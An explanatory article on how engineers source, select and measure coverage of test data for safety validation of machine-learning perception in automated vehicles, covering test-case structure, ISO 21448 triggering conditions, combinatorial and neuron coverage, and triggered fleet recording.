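# Sourcing and selecting test data for the safety validation of machine-learning perception

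## What a perception test case is and what it is meant to prove

A perception component is software, usually a neural network, that turns raw data from cameras, radar or lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the surroundings. In an automated car, the description is typically a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. Other software uses this list to plan the car's path, so errors in the list can cause errors in driving. Typical errors include underestimating a road user's speed, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist, and missing a road user altogether (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*).

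Before anyone trusts a machine-learning perception component in traffic, engineers run it on sensor data for which they already know the right answer and count its errors. The usefulness of this count depends on where the data came from and how the engineers chose them. Most of the literature concerns road vehicles, but the same problem arises in trains, aircraft and construction machinery.

### A pedestrian detector

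*Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) provides the running example, a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in a British town. A camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, and a neural network draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each pedestrian it finds. The car has to stop if someone is crossing. The paper derives requirements for the detector from this rule. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must find every pedestrian on or close to the crossing, miss none of them in more than one frame in five, and place each within 50 centimetres of their true position.

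These numbers come from the car around the detector. The software that receives the boxes ignores a change that lasts only one frame, so an isolated miss does no harm. The 50 metres are the authors' figure for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h on a damp road, losing 20 km/h every second. (Steady braking at that rate takes about 25 metres, so the figure leaves a good margin.)

The requirements apply only inside the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, light and other conditions the makers designed the system for. Here the ODD is British roads in daylight and variable weather. The car must not drive itself at night, so the detector's results on night images, good or bad, are weak evidence of whether it meets the requirements.

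### The parts of a test case

Suppose the input to a test case is a one-second clip of 30 frames, in which a woman in a grey coat stands at the kerb 50 metres ahead, half hidden by a parked van, in light rain. The ground truth is the correct answer: a box around her in every frame and her measured position. A description of the conditions records the rain, daylight, distance and van, so that engineers know which conditions the system failed in if it fails. The pass rule determines whether the output matches the ground truth closely enough to pass. Hoss and colleagues divide a test in much the same way, into a scenario, a reference, a metric and a criterion.

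Pass rules are harder to write than they look. A limit of one miss in five allows six misses in the clip. If all six come in a row, the detector loses the woman for a fifth of a second, and the requirement leaves unclear whether that passes. The rule must also define when a box counts as detecting her. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the detector's box and the true box share, divided by the area they cover together. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.45 counts as a miss. The *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) is meant to get testers to state such choices openly, so that others can compare their results.

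Ground truth can be wrong too, since people draw most of the boxes by hand. For the crossing detector, Gauerhof and her co-authors require each ground-truth box to enclose the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would. If a box cuts off an arm, a detector can appear to meet the 50-centimetre limit while breaking it. They also sorted the detector's apparent errors on a set of test videos into ten categories, one of which was missing labels, a fault in the ground truth.

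A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the component fails to report, and the car may then keep driving towards a person. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist. It may make the car brake sharply, and the car behind may run into it. Most detectors attach a confidence score to each box, and lowering the score a box needs to count as a detection reduces misses but increases false alarms.

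Gauerhof and her co-authors measured their detector on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. The miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels, was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. It was 8% for pedestrians in full view and 100 to 200 pixels tall, 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall, and 62% for pedestrians of that smaller size with more than three quarters of the body hidden. A person far away fills few pixels, so the requirement at 50 metres concerns the pedestrian sizes on which the detector did worst.

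Some misses also matter more than others. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) points out that a car at 30 km/h that overlooks a pedestrian 500 metres away is in no danger of hitting anyone, yet common metrics count this miss the same as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the bonnet. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines patterns of error that can be dangerous, such as misses within 20 metres of the car in at least 30% of the frames of a drive.

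Developers usually divide their data into three parts: training data to fit the network, validation data to choose between variants and settings, and test data for the final measurement. ("Validation" here is a step in development, unlike safety validation, which checks whether the finished system is right for its use.) According to Willers and colleagues, the separation often fails in practice, and the test score then comes out too high. Consecutive video frames, or several recordings of one street, put near-copies in both the training and the test data, and developers who train until the test score is good enough have in effect tuned the network to the test.

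### Why the data take the place of a specification

Testers of ordinary software use a specification to sort the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then try a few from each. Testers can't do this for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can specify in pixels everything a pedestrian may look like. Willers and colleagues see this as the reason for using deep learning.

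In software testing, the oracle problem is the lack of a general rule for the correct output. *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers instead have labels, each of which is a specification for exactly one data point. A requirement such as "a person should be detected" is easy to write, but a computer can check it only if it also states how to treat people who are partly hidden or far away. Sorting the images into classes helps little, because there is no good way to define the boundaries in terms of pixels except very close to a single image. Ten thousand labelled images therefore specify the correct output only for those images, and what the detector should do between them has to be inferred.

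The older automotive standard ISO 26262 assumes that developers can specify all functionality. Hoss and colleagues report the view that perception cannot be fully specified, except in so far as the training set is its specification, and that perception testing is therefore incomplete in general. Partial specifications do exist. For example, if a tester shifts an image sideways, the detector's bounding boxes should shift with it, and checking this requires no new labels. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in both versions of the image still passes this check. For most of what matters, the people who select the labelled examples also decide what the component has to be able to do, and any condition they leave out goes unchecked.

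### From a weakness to an accident

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module that may fail to identify road objects under certain conditions without any hardware fault. The module is in the class QM, for which ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

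ISO (2022) describes a chain of cause and effect that begins with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit to what the component can do. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition, some circumstance of the scene, activates it and makes the component's output wrong. The wrong output, alone or together with errors elsewhere in the system, can lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour, such as failing to brake. Harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

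Gauerhof recounts a fatal crash that fits the scheme well. The perception function of Tesla's Autopilot misclassified a truck with a white tarpaulin as it crossed the road. The driver could still have prevented the crash but was not steering, and the car hit the truck. False alarms also have triggering conditions. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

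Engineers can follow the chain backwards to find the data they need. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) does this for a car passing parked vehicles. The weakness is that the car cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do, because its specification does not cover hidden areas. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The analysis leads to a requirement, among others, that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. For testing, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a similar route from the ODD through triggering conditions to concrete scenarios, which the vehicle passes or fails based on its response.

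The difficult part is identifying the trigger correctly. Gauerhof and her co-authors examined the crossing detector on videos from one location. The video with the most errors showed a snowy day, but when they went through the frames, they found that most of the errors concerned two pedestrians who hardly stood out from the background. This is consistent with the wider results, in which the miss rate for small pedestrians in full view was lower in snow (39%) than overall (47%). The inspection covered only eight videos, sorted by hand, so it does not establish how common such cases are. Still, a team that had responded by ordering more images of snow would have spent its money on the wrong data.

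### Estimating failures and finding them

Test results matter for safety as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument has a gap to cross. Salay and colleagues quote two sample claims from earlier work, one that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, the other that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. Nothing in the second figure yields the first. Their own template starts from a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among the dangerous patterns of error, and then among the conditions that affect perception. For each condition the argument needs to know how often it occurs and how often the component errs when it does. In simplified form, for misses:

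overall miss rate = sum over all conditions of (share of pedestrians met in the condition × miss rate in the condition)

Engineers use test data both to estimate how often a perception component fails in operation and to find conditions in which its miss rate is high, including conditions that nobody has yet thought to list.

A single test set is poorly suited to both estimating a detector's overall miss rate and revealing its weaknesses. Suppose the detector misses 1% of ordinary pedestrians and 30% of those who blend into the background, and that one pedestrian in a thousand blends in. The overall miss rate is then 1.03%. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians that mirrors real traffic gives a fair estimate of that rate, but it contains only about ten who blend in. The detector misses about three of them, along with about a hundred others, so the team is unlikely to notice a pattern. If the team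 instead fills half the set with pedestrians who blend in, the weakness is obvious, but the measured miss rate is 15.5%, fifteen times too high. Weighting the results can correct this only if the team knows how common such pedestrians are in real traffic.

Willers and colleagues argue that a test score carries over to operation only if the training data, the test data and the data met on the road are independent samples from the same distribution, so deliberately adding rare scenes may distort the estimate. They also doubt that a separate set of rare scenes would help much. A network responds to pixel values rather than to what a scene means to a person, so it is hard to predict what will be rare and critical for the network, as with the two pedestrians in the snow.

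Abrecht and colleagues conclude that a statistical test on a held-back share of the data is not enough, and that developers need several diverse test sets, each with its own purpose. They sketch eight:

| Test set | Data | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary held-back data | Average performance |
| Invariance in the domain | Synthetic images across the known conditions | Whether performance stays level as conditions vary |
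| Network corner cases | Real images selected as new and relevant | Behaviour in rare cases |
| System corner cases | Simulated driving in rare situations | The network's part in the behaviour of the whole vehicle |
| Vision hazards | Real images with known visual hazards | Worst-case behaviour |
| Input perturbations | Real images that testers have altered | Robustness to the alteration |
| Controlled shift | A related dataset, for example from another camera | Robustness to a small change in the data |
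| Consistency over time | Image sequences from test drives | Whether outputs agree from frame to frame |

Only the standard set is meant to measure average performance. The authors say it addresses none of the safety concerns they consider, though everything else builds on it. They want the component to meet a separate threshold on every set, so that a good average cannot make up for brittleness. They support this with reasoning and report no trial in which eight sets exposed more weaknesses than one large set of equal cost. They also concede that methods for judging whether a test set is adequate are still at an early stage.

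WildDash, a public dataset of road scenes described in *test data for dependable computer vision applications*, follows the hazard approach by collecting images with known visual hazards. It also supports negative tests, in which testers expect the algorithm to fail and check that it fails properly, for example by signalling high uncertainty.

Engineers can build test sets in three ways. They can record new data with real sensors, either by driving in the conditions they want or by staging them. They can filter existing datasets for scenes that match a condition. Or they can generate data in a simulator, varying parameters such as the height of the sun, the colour of a coat or the distance to the kerb.

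## Specifying the conditions to be tested and measuring what is missing

Engineers first have to decide which conditions their test data should contain, whether they record, filter or generate it. Without a list of these conditions, they cannot tell what a test set lacks, however large it is. For a pedestrian detector, they can list the light, weather, distances and obstructions in which it has to find people, even though nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like.

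### From a safety requirement to a data requirement

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for building the safety case of a machine-learning component, starting from dangers to the whole system and working down to the data. One of its examples is the requirement for Gauerhof's crossing detector.

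Engineers first turn such a requirement into others that they can measure on the network's output. Some concern performance, such as requiring a reported position to be within 5 pixels of the true one. Others concern robustness, which means maintaining performance when conditions change. For example, the detector might have to find people in any pose and in all the lighting conditions in which the car will operate.

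Many data requirements follow from the need for robustness. The model must cope with changes in lighting and pose, which Hawkins and colleagues call dimensions of variation, so the data must vary in the same ways. If a car drives at all hours, its makers need images from all times of day, including images taken in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on country roads and under street lamps in town.

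The guidance sorts data requirements under four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant data match the domain where the system will operate. The camera must be mounted where it will be on the finished vehicle, which rules out aerial views, and images for a European system must contain European road furniture. JAAD, the collection of driving videos that Gauerhof's team used to test their detector, has careful labels and people in many poses, but few types of crossing. A team that uses it may have to explain why so few types are acceptable for the roads where its system will operate.

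Completeness is the extent to which the data cover the dimensions of variation, and most of the difficulties below concern it. Accuracy depends mainly on the labels. For example, a requirement to locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres is ambiguous until someone chooses which part of the body to measure, because a person fills many pixels. The guidance suggests recording the edge of the person nearest the road. Small labelling decisions like this can change results a good deal. In a medical study that the guidance cites, one model's measured errors fell by 30% when the same three eye specialists adjudicated their disagreements over labels instead of taking a majority vote.

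Balance concerns how many samples a dataset has of each kind. For example, 93.6% of the training data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure came from men. Equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have corrected this imbalance, so engineers have to check the balance of features such as sex or weather as well as the balance of the classes the model distinguishes. They also have to specify the balance they want, which depends on whether the dataset is for finding weaknesses or estimating average performance.

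*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system. It groups its data requirements under the same four headings and includes a table linking them to the safety requirements they support. One data requirement is that every sample with pedestrians contain exactly one. A test set built this way has no groups and no pedestrians partly hidden behind a companion, so its results apply only where pedestrians walk alone.

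### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends this discipline to the whole life of a dataset. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. A team writes the requirements, designs the dataset (its sources, metadata and division into training and test data), and then collects and labels the data. Next it verifies that the data meet the requirements and validates that they suit their intended use. The team must then maintain the dataset, because roads, vehicles and the system itself change. During the requirements, design and collection stages, engineers also run safety analyses to find shortcomings in the data, and their findings can become new requirements.

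Each dataset requirement links to the safety requirement behind it, and engineers can follow the link in both directions. If someone proposes dropping the recordings of wet roads, engineers can look up which safety requirement would lose its evidence. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes a detector that judges whether the car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. One requirement is that its accuracy differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads. To check this, the test data need labels for area and road surface, and enough samples of each to reveal so small a difference.

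ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties of a safe dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence of them in the published descriptions of well-known datasets. The table gives their ratings for three large public driving datasets.

| Property | Evidence they looked for | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks or a measured label error | Partial | Partial | Partial |
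| Completeness | Coverage targets, or checks for missing metadata | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Signs that the data correspond to the real phenomenon | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data, or checks for leakage | Partial | None | None |
| Integrity | Controls against corruption and processing errors | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Representativeness | Comparison of the data with the intended ODD | Partial | Partial | Partial |
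| Temporality | Attention to ageing, drift and updates | None | Partial | Partial |
| Traceability | Records from which others can reconstruct how the data were used | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Objective evaluation procedures | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

The publishers documented their sensors and evaluation tools well, but none gave explicit evidence of completeness or representativeness, and a claim to have tested the whole ODD depends on both. These ratings measure documentation, so a dataset with excellent coverage would still get "partial" if its publishers had never stated a target.

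Abbaspour and colleagues also work through an example of their own, a dataset for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. One requirement is that the training and validation sets contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. The checking procedure must accept 11,000 annotated images and reject 9,000. It must also reject a set of 11,000 images if only 9,500 are annotated, which reveals the 1,500 that missed the annotation step. Another requirement is that no annotated pedestrian be more than 70% hidden, so a pedestrian at 70.0% passes and one at 70.1% fails. Engineers then use their experience to guess likely errors. In this example, they suspect that the network will mistake shadows for obstacles, so they add simulated scenes with difficult shadows to the test set.

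The case has no real dataset behind it, and its requirements are easier to check than to justify. Ten thousand annotated images of a single sunny street would satisfy the size requirement. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the paper gives no calculation they could use to do so. The requirement on hidden pedestrians sets a maximum but no minimum, so a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass. The maximum also excludes some of the hardest cases, such as the small, mostly hidden pedestrians on whom Gauerhof's detector performed badly. A useful requirement would set a minimum number of pedestrians at each level of occlusion (the share of the body that is hidden), and probably at each level in rain, in low sun and at a distance, although the number of combinations would then grow very quickly.

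### Counting combinations

Hawkins and colleagues show how quickly with a system that recognises 43 types of road sign. They divide the day into seven periods, from early morning to night, and the weather into seven kinds. Occlusion has eight levels, from 0 to 70% in steps of ten. The number of combinations is

43 signs × 7 times × 7 weathers × 8 occlusion levels = 16,856

If the dataset is labelled, a computer can list which of the 16,856 combinations have no data. It might find no example of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The total depends on how finely the engineers divide each dimension. Occlusion is continuous, and dividing it into steps of 5% instead of 10% would raise the total to 31,605. The guidance therefore calls for engineers to justify the steps they choose. It also acknowledges that most practical systems cannot achieve completeness, so the team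 has to identify the gaps and argue that they do not undermine the system's safety.

Software testers have a cheaper method, pairwise testing, in which every pair of values has to occur together at least once. In the road-sign example there are six ways to choose two of the four dimensions:

| Dimensions | Pairs of values |
|---|---|
| Sign and occlusion | 43 × 8 = 344 |
| Sign and time | 43 × 7 = 301 |
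| Sign and weather | 43 × 7 = 301 |
| Time and occlusion | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Weather and occlusion | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Time and weather | 7 × 7 = 49 |
| Total | 1,107 |

Each test case covers six of these pairs. Since a case shows one sign at one level of occlusion, covering the pairs in the first row takes at least 344 cases. If the team rotates times and weather conditions suitably, those 344 cases also cover all the other pairs, so the team needs only about 2% of the full set.

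A pairwise test set leaves out most combinations of three or more conditions. In a set of 344 cases, the 40 mph sign appears eight times, once at each level of occlusion, so the half-hidden sign is tested in only one of the 49 possible combinations of weather and time of day. The whole example has 7,315 combinations of three values, and 344 cases can contain at most 1,376 of them. Pairwise testing therefore assumes that two conditions together are enough to bring out most failures. Hawkins and colleagues describe a situation in which this assumption could fail, where a car uses its high beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, as another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. A pairwise set could contain every pair of these conditions without containing all of them together.

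Testers can raise the standard to triples or larger combinations. A test set is *k*-wise complete if, for any *k* of the dimensions, every combination of their values occurs at least once. When *k* is 1, each value has to appear at least once, and when *k* equals the number of dimensions, the set has to contain every possible combination of values. Covering all triples in the road-sign example would take at least 2,408 cases. Engineers who plan test-track experiments have to make the same choice, and they also have to stage each combination.

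### Finding a gap and filling it

Most teams already have some data and want to know how far it falls short. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, define a score for this, called *k*-projection coverage. For every choice of *k* dimensions they count the samples in each combination of values, ignoring any beyond the number required:

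*k*-projection coverage = required samples that the dataset contains ÷ all required samples

Experts assign each value a weight according to its importance, and multiplying the weights in a combination gives the required number of images. If rain and a curved road each have a weight of 2, then a dataset needs 2 × 2 = 4 images of curved roads in rain. Experts can also declare combinations impossible, which removes them from the count. Teams that filter existing datasets sometimes similarly weight subsets by risk.

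The score depends heavily on *k*. In an example with three dimensions, each with three values of weight 2, Cheng and colleagues take six samples. Three have one combination of values, two have another and one has a third, and no two combinations share a value. Coverage is 15 out of 18 (83%) for single values, 18 out of 108 (17%) for pairs and, by the same formula, 3% for triples. A claim of "83% coverage" therefore means little unless the team also states *k* and the weights.

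Twenty dimensions of three values each give about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives 30,780.) This difference is the main reason for using projections. Finding the single new sample that adds most to the coverage of triples is still computationally hard, and the team uses an integer optimisation program for it.

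Their prototype applies the method to a camera system that detects the car in front, using six dimensions: the weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), whether the road is straight or curved, whether it has one lane or two on the car's side, which lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether one is coming the other way. These dimensions give 70 pairs of values, one of which is impossible because a car cannot be in the second lane when its side of the road has only one.

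The team began with five existing images. The program recorded which pairs of values these covered, then searched for the combination of six values that would add the most missing pairs. The first combination was a sunny, straight, two-lane road with the car in the second lane and no vehicle ahead or oncoming. A plug-in for the driving simulator CARLA set up that scene and took a picture, and the program updated its count of covered pairs. After six new images, the set covered every possible pair.

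Eleven images are too few for a safety test, and Cheng and colleagues present them only to demonstrate the loop. They do not report running a detector on the images, so it is unknown whether the six added images would have revealed more failures than six chosen at random.

### Conditions missing from the list

All these scores are relative to a list that people wrote, so a test set can reach 100% and contain no example of a condition that nobody thought of. *PCICF* (2025) repeats an example from the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. A list of weather, time of day and occlusion would not reveal that gap. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) regard such surprises as unavoidable in an open environment, where some conditions are unknown in advance and others appear only later.

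One way to lengthen the list is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a system. Applied to a dataset, "no" might lead them to notice that it has no pedestrians at night. CV-HAZOP, a version for computer vision, applies the guidewords to things that shape an image, such as the light sources, the objects and the camera. Applying "less" to the contrast between a person and the background would have added the two pedestrians whom Gauerhof's detector kept missing in the snow, and applying "more" to speed would have added the skateboarder, but the right guideword is easy to pick in hindsight. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, HAZOP takes a lot of work and depends on the experts' judgement. It also yields no numbers, so a team learns that a condition could matter but not how often it occurs.

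Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident. Starting from a collision with a pedestrian, for example, engineers trace the possible causes until they reach one in the data, such as too few examples of people stepping out from behind vehicles. This links a gap in the data to a specific harm, but it only works for harms that someone has already identified.

A network responds to pixels, a problem that a longer list of conditions does not solve. Dividing the data into cells, one for each combination of conditions, is useful in testing when the images within a cell are roughly interchangeable. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) calls this assumption the "uniformity hypothesis". Under it, every image in a cell has the same probability of making the system fail, and testers should keep dividing the cells until they expect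 this to be true. Gauerhof's snow video is an example of a cell that needs dividing, but to divide it in the right place, testers would already have to know that contrast was the problem.

Even in a uniform cell, one image is weak evidence. A detector that fails on 30% of the images in a cell will still pass a single test there seven times out of ten. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate how many tests it would take to check a developer's claim that the failure rate in a cell is 5%, give or take half a percentage point. Even if the testers accept a one-in-five risk of a wrong verdict in either direction, they need at least 9,326 tests, of which no more than 513 may fail. Doing this for all 16,856 cells of the road-sign example would take about 157 million images. Wiesbrock and Großmann agree that such numbers are excessive, and suggest generating test data and concentrating the tests where they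 improve the estimate most.

This objection is weaker against pairwise sets than it looks. In the set of 344 road signs, each kind of weather can appear about 49 times, spread over different signs and times of day. Testers can pool the results for heavy fog and have a fair chance of noticing if the system does badly in it. A particular sign may appear in heavy fog only once, so they cannot pool results for that combination.

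### An experiment with the COCO dataset

Wiesbrock and Großmann also tried combinatorial selection on real images, using the object detector CenterNet and COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs. They sorted the photographs with a crude scheme of four categories (person, vehicle, outdoor and accessory), then picked test sets in which every pair, every triple or every group of four values occurred. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same size, and they repeated the series several times.

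The results on the combinatorial sets did not reproduce the quality figures the detector's developers had given. As the combinations grew from pairs to triples and groups of four, the test sets resembled the original data less and less. The paper concludes that *n*-wise testing will "never" reproduce a developer's figures.

A further experiment used a collection of pedestrian photographs labelled with attributes. The network's developers reported an accuracy of about 95.5%, but a test set that weighted every combination of attributes equally gave a clearly different figure. The result came closer to the reported accuracy when the researchers kept each attribute as common as it was in the collection, and closer still when they also modelled how attributes depend on one another (as height depends on age, for example). They therefore propose adding a probability to every cell, so that the list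 of conditions also records how common each one is.

"Never" is a strong word for experiments with two networks, and a team that knows how common each cell is can reweight its results. The distortion is to be expected from any test set enriched with rare cases, and is a good reason not to quote the pass rate on a pairwise set as the system's accuracy. The study did not measure whether the combinatorial sets revealed more weaknesses than the random ones, which would be the main reason to use them. Its test images also came from the training data, on which a network usually does better than on new images.

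### Coverage inside the network

A different approach does away with the list of conditions and looks at the network itself. Programmers have long measured the share of a program's lines that their tests run. For a neural network this is nearly useless, because almost any image runs the same lines, and the behaviour depends on the numbers that the network has learned. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. A network consists of many small computing units, or neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. A unit counts as activated if its number exceeds a threshold that the tester has chosen:

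neuron coverage = units activated by at least one test input ÷ all units

The share of a network's units that a test set activates may reveal gaps in testing, because a unit that no test has activated may hold behaviour that no test has examined. *DeepXplore* reports that this measure distinguishes between test sets far better than the share of code lines executed, though code coverage is a weak standard of comparison. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, which suggested that even a large test set could leave much of a network unexamined.

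Later results were less encouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the units of a network, and reports failures in unusual cases even after coverage had reached 100%. Rueß and Burton write that a single test case can be enough for full coverage. These figures can differ so much because the score depends on the network and on the threshold, which a tester can lower to get a higher score.

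High coverage would still be useful if it correlated with safe behaviour, but *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports only a limited correlation with robustness. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (2020) concludes from a series of computer-vision experiments that high coverage does not show that the test data are sufficient. Cheng and colleagues had already suggested a reason. Developers cannot decide what an individual unit stands for and can only try to work it out afterwards. A unit may respond to a pedestrian in sunshine and to one in a snowstorm, so activating it with the pedestrian in sunshine does not test the pedestrian in the snowstorm. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless included DeepXplore among their examples of verification evidence, but cautioned that it is not strictly analogous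 to traditional coverage.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several finer measures that researchers developed in response. One divides the range of values that each unit produced during training into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. Others count the units that the tests push outside their training range. "Surprise adequacy" scores how unusual each test input is compared with the training data as a whole. These scores are harder to maximise than the original measure, but a high score still does not show that the network gave the right answers.

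No single score has replaced neuron coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still studies the whole family of coverage measures and adds measures for entire layers. Activations can also be used after testing. Rueß and Burton describe monitors that compare the pattern of activated units during operation with the patterns from training, so that the system can treat its output as less reliable when the input is unfamiliar.

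Work based on ISO/PAS 8800 continues to use named conditions. To check a dataset, Abbaspour and colleagues recommend only methods that examine its contents and written requirements, not the network's internals. They also list the limits of coverage scores, whether computed from the inputs or from the network's units, among the field's open problems.

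## Recording new data with sensors

If a coverage check shows that a test set has too few pedestrians half hidden by parked vans in the rain, the most direct remedy is to send out a car with the right sensors and record more. The recordings will contain real drops on the lens and real sensor noise, but the team has little control over who crosses the road. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) rate real recordings better than simulated and AI-generated data on accuracy and coverage of rare events, but worse than both on cost, control and reproducibility. These ratings rest on judgement, and the one for rare events is debatable because a simulator can produce a rare scene on demand once somebody has thought of it.

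### Planning and driving the routes

Abbaspour and colleagues treat route planning as a series of decisions. After each drive, the team checks which required conditions are still missing and picks the next route to cover as many of them as possible in the fewest kilometres. For the crossing detector, a shopping street on a wet November afternoon could provide rain, parked vans and pedestrians in one drive. The team can choose the street and time and wait for rain, but it can't control whether a passer-by steps out from behind a van.

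### Deciding what to store

The simplest policy is to store everything. One full-HD colour camera taking 30 images a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour before compression, and a test car usually carries several cameras as well as lidar and radar. dSPACE (2021), a supplier of automotive test systems, described most companies' philosophy as "collect everything and choose when I know better", but considered it unnecessary to record whole test drives continuously.

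A complete log preserves the proportions of ordinary traffic. A team can count how many of the recorded pedestrians were half hidden or walking in rain, and weight its test results accordingly. The log also keeps scenes whose importance nobody recognised during recording.

With triggered recording, software in the car saves a clip only when something of interest happens. The simplest triggers compare a signal with a fixed limit. In *IDA Intelligent Data Recording for Automated Driving*, Wurst, Botsch and Utschick set limits of 0.6 g for braking or accelerating and 0.7 g for sideways acceleration, and also use the time left before a collision. Even hard braking can fall below such a limit. If a car stops for the woman at the kerb by losing 20 km/h every second, the rate assumed in the crossing example, it brakes at 0.57 g and a 0.6 g trigger saves nothing.

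Other triggers respond to the content of a scene, such as an object that a network has recognised. If that network is the detector under test, the trigger will skip the pedestrians that the detector misses. Teams can avoid this by using contradictions as triggers. In shadow mode, for example, new software runs in the background without controlling the car, and the car saves a clip when the software's output doesn't match the driver's actions. Because teams' data needs keep changing, *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes having a language model write the triggers from users' requests.

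Manufacturers now use triggers in cars to record data while customers drive. BMW has been able to collect camera clips from customers' cars in the European Union since April 2026, with the owner's consent. BMWBlog's *BMW Is Using Customer Cars To Make Safety Systems Better* (2026) lists hard braking, sudden swerving and activation of the emergency brake among the triggers. Each clip lasts at most 120 seconds and comes with the car's speed and steering angle. Volkswagen is extending a similar programme from Germany to about 40 European countries, according to a report in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, *Vozači Volkswagenovih automobila, biste li dijelili ove podatke s drugima?* Volkswagen's engineers are interested in cyclists and pedestrians, for example at junctions near primary schools.

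Such fleets cover enormous distances, but their recording triggers mostly respond to what the driver or the car did. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian who then waits at the kerb, nobody brakes and the car records no clip of the miss. The clips are therefore a good source of near-accidents but a poor basis for calculating a miss rate.

### Recording only what the dataset lacks

A fixed trigger goes on saving the same kind of scene long after the team has enough of it. Reis and colleagues' "Fast Data" proposal makes the decision depend on the data already collected. The car holds a target for what the dataset should contain and a compact summary of what it contains so far. For each new sample, software in the car estimates

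value of the sample = how far it would reduce the gap between the dataset and the target

The car keeps the sample if its value is high enough, then updates the summary. For example, if the target is 500 clips of half-hidden pedestrians in rain and the dataset has only 20, the car saves every such clip it records until the dataset has 500.

The paper does not build the full system or validate it on the road, and leaves both to future work. It cites one example implementation, which Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams*. The car would have to use limited computing power to recognise rain and half-hidden pedestrians while driving, and somebody would still have to include them in the target. A dataset steered in this way also no longer reflects how often each condition occurs in traffic, so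 the team needs to count that separately.

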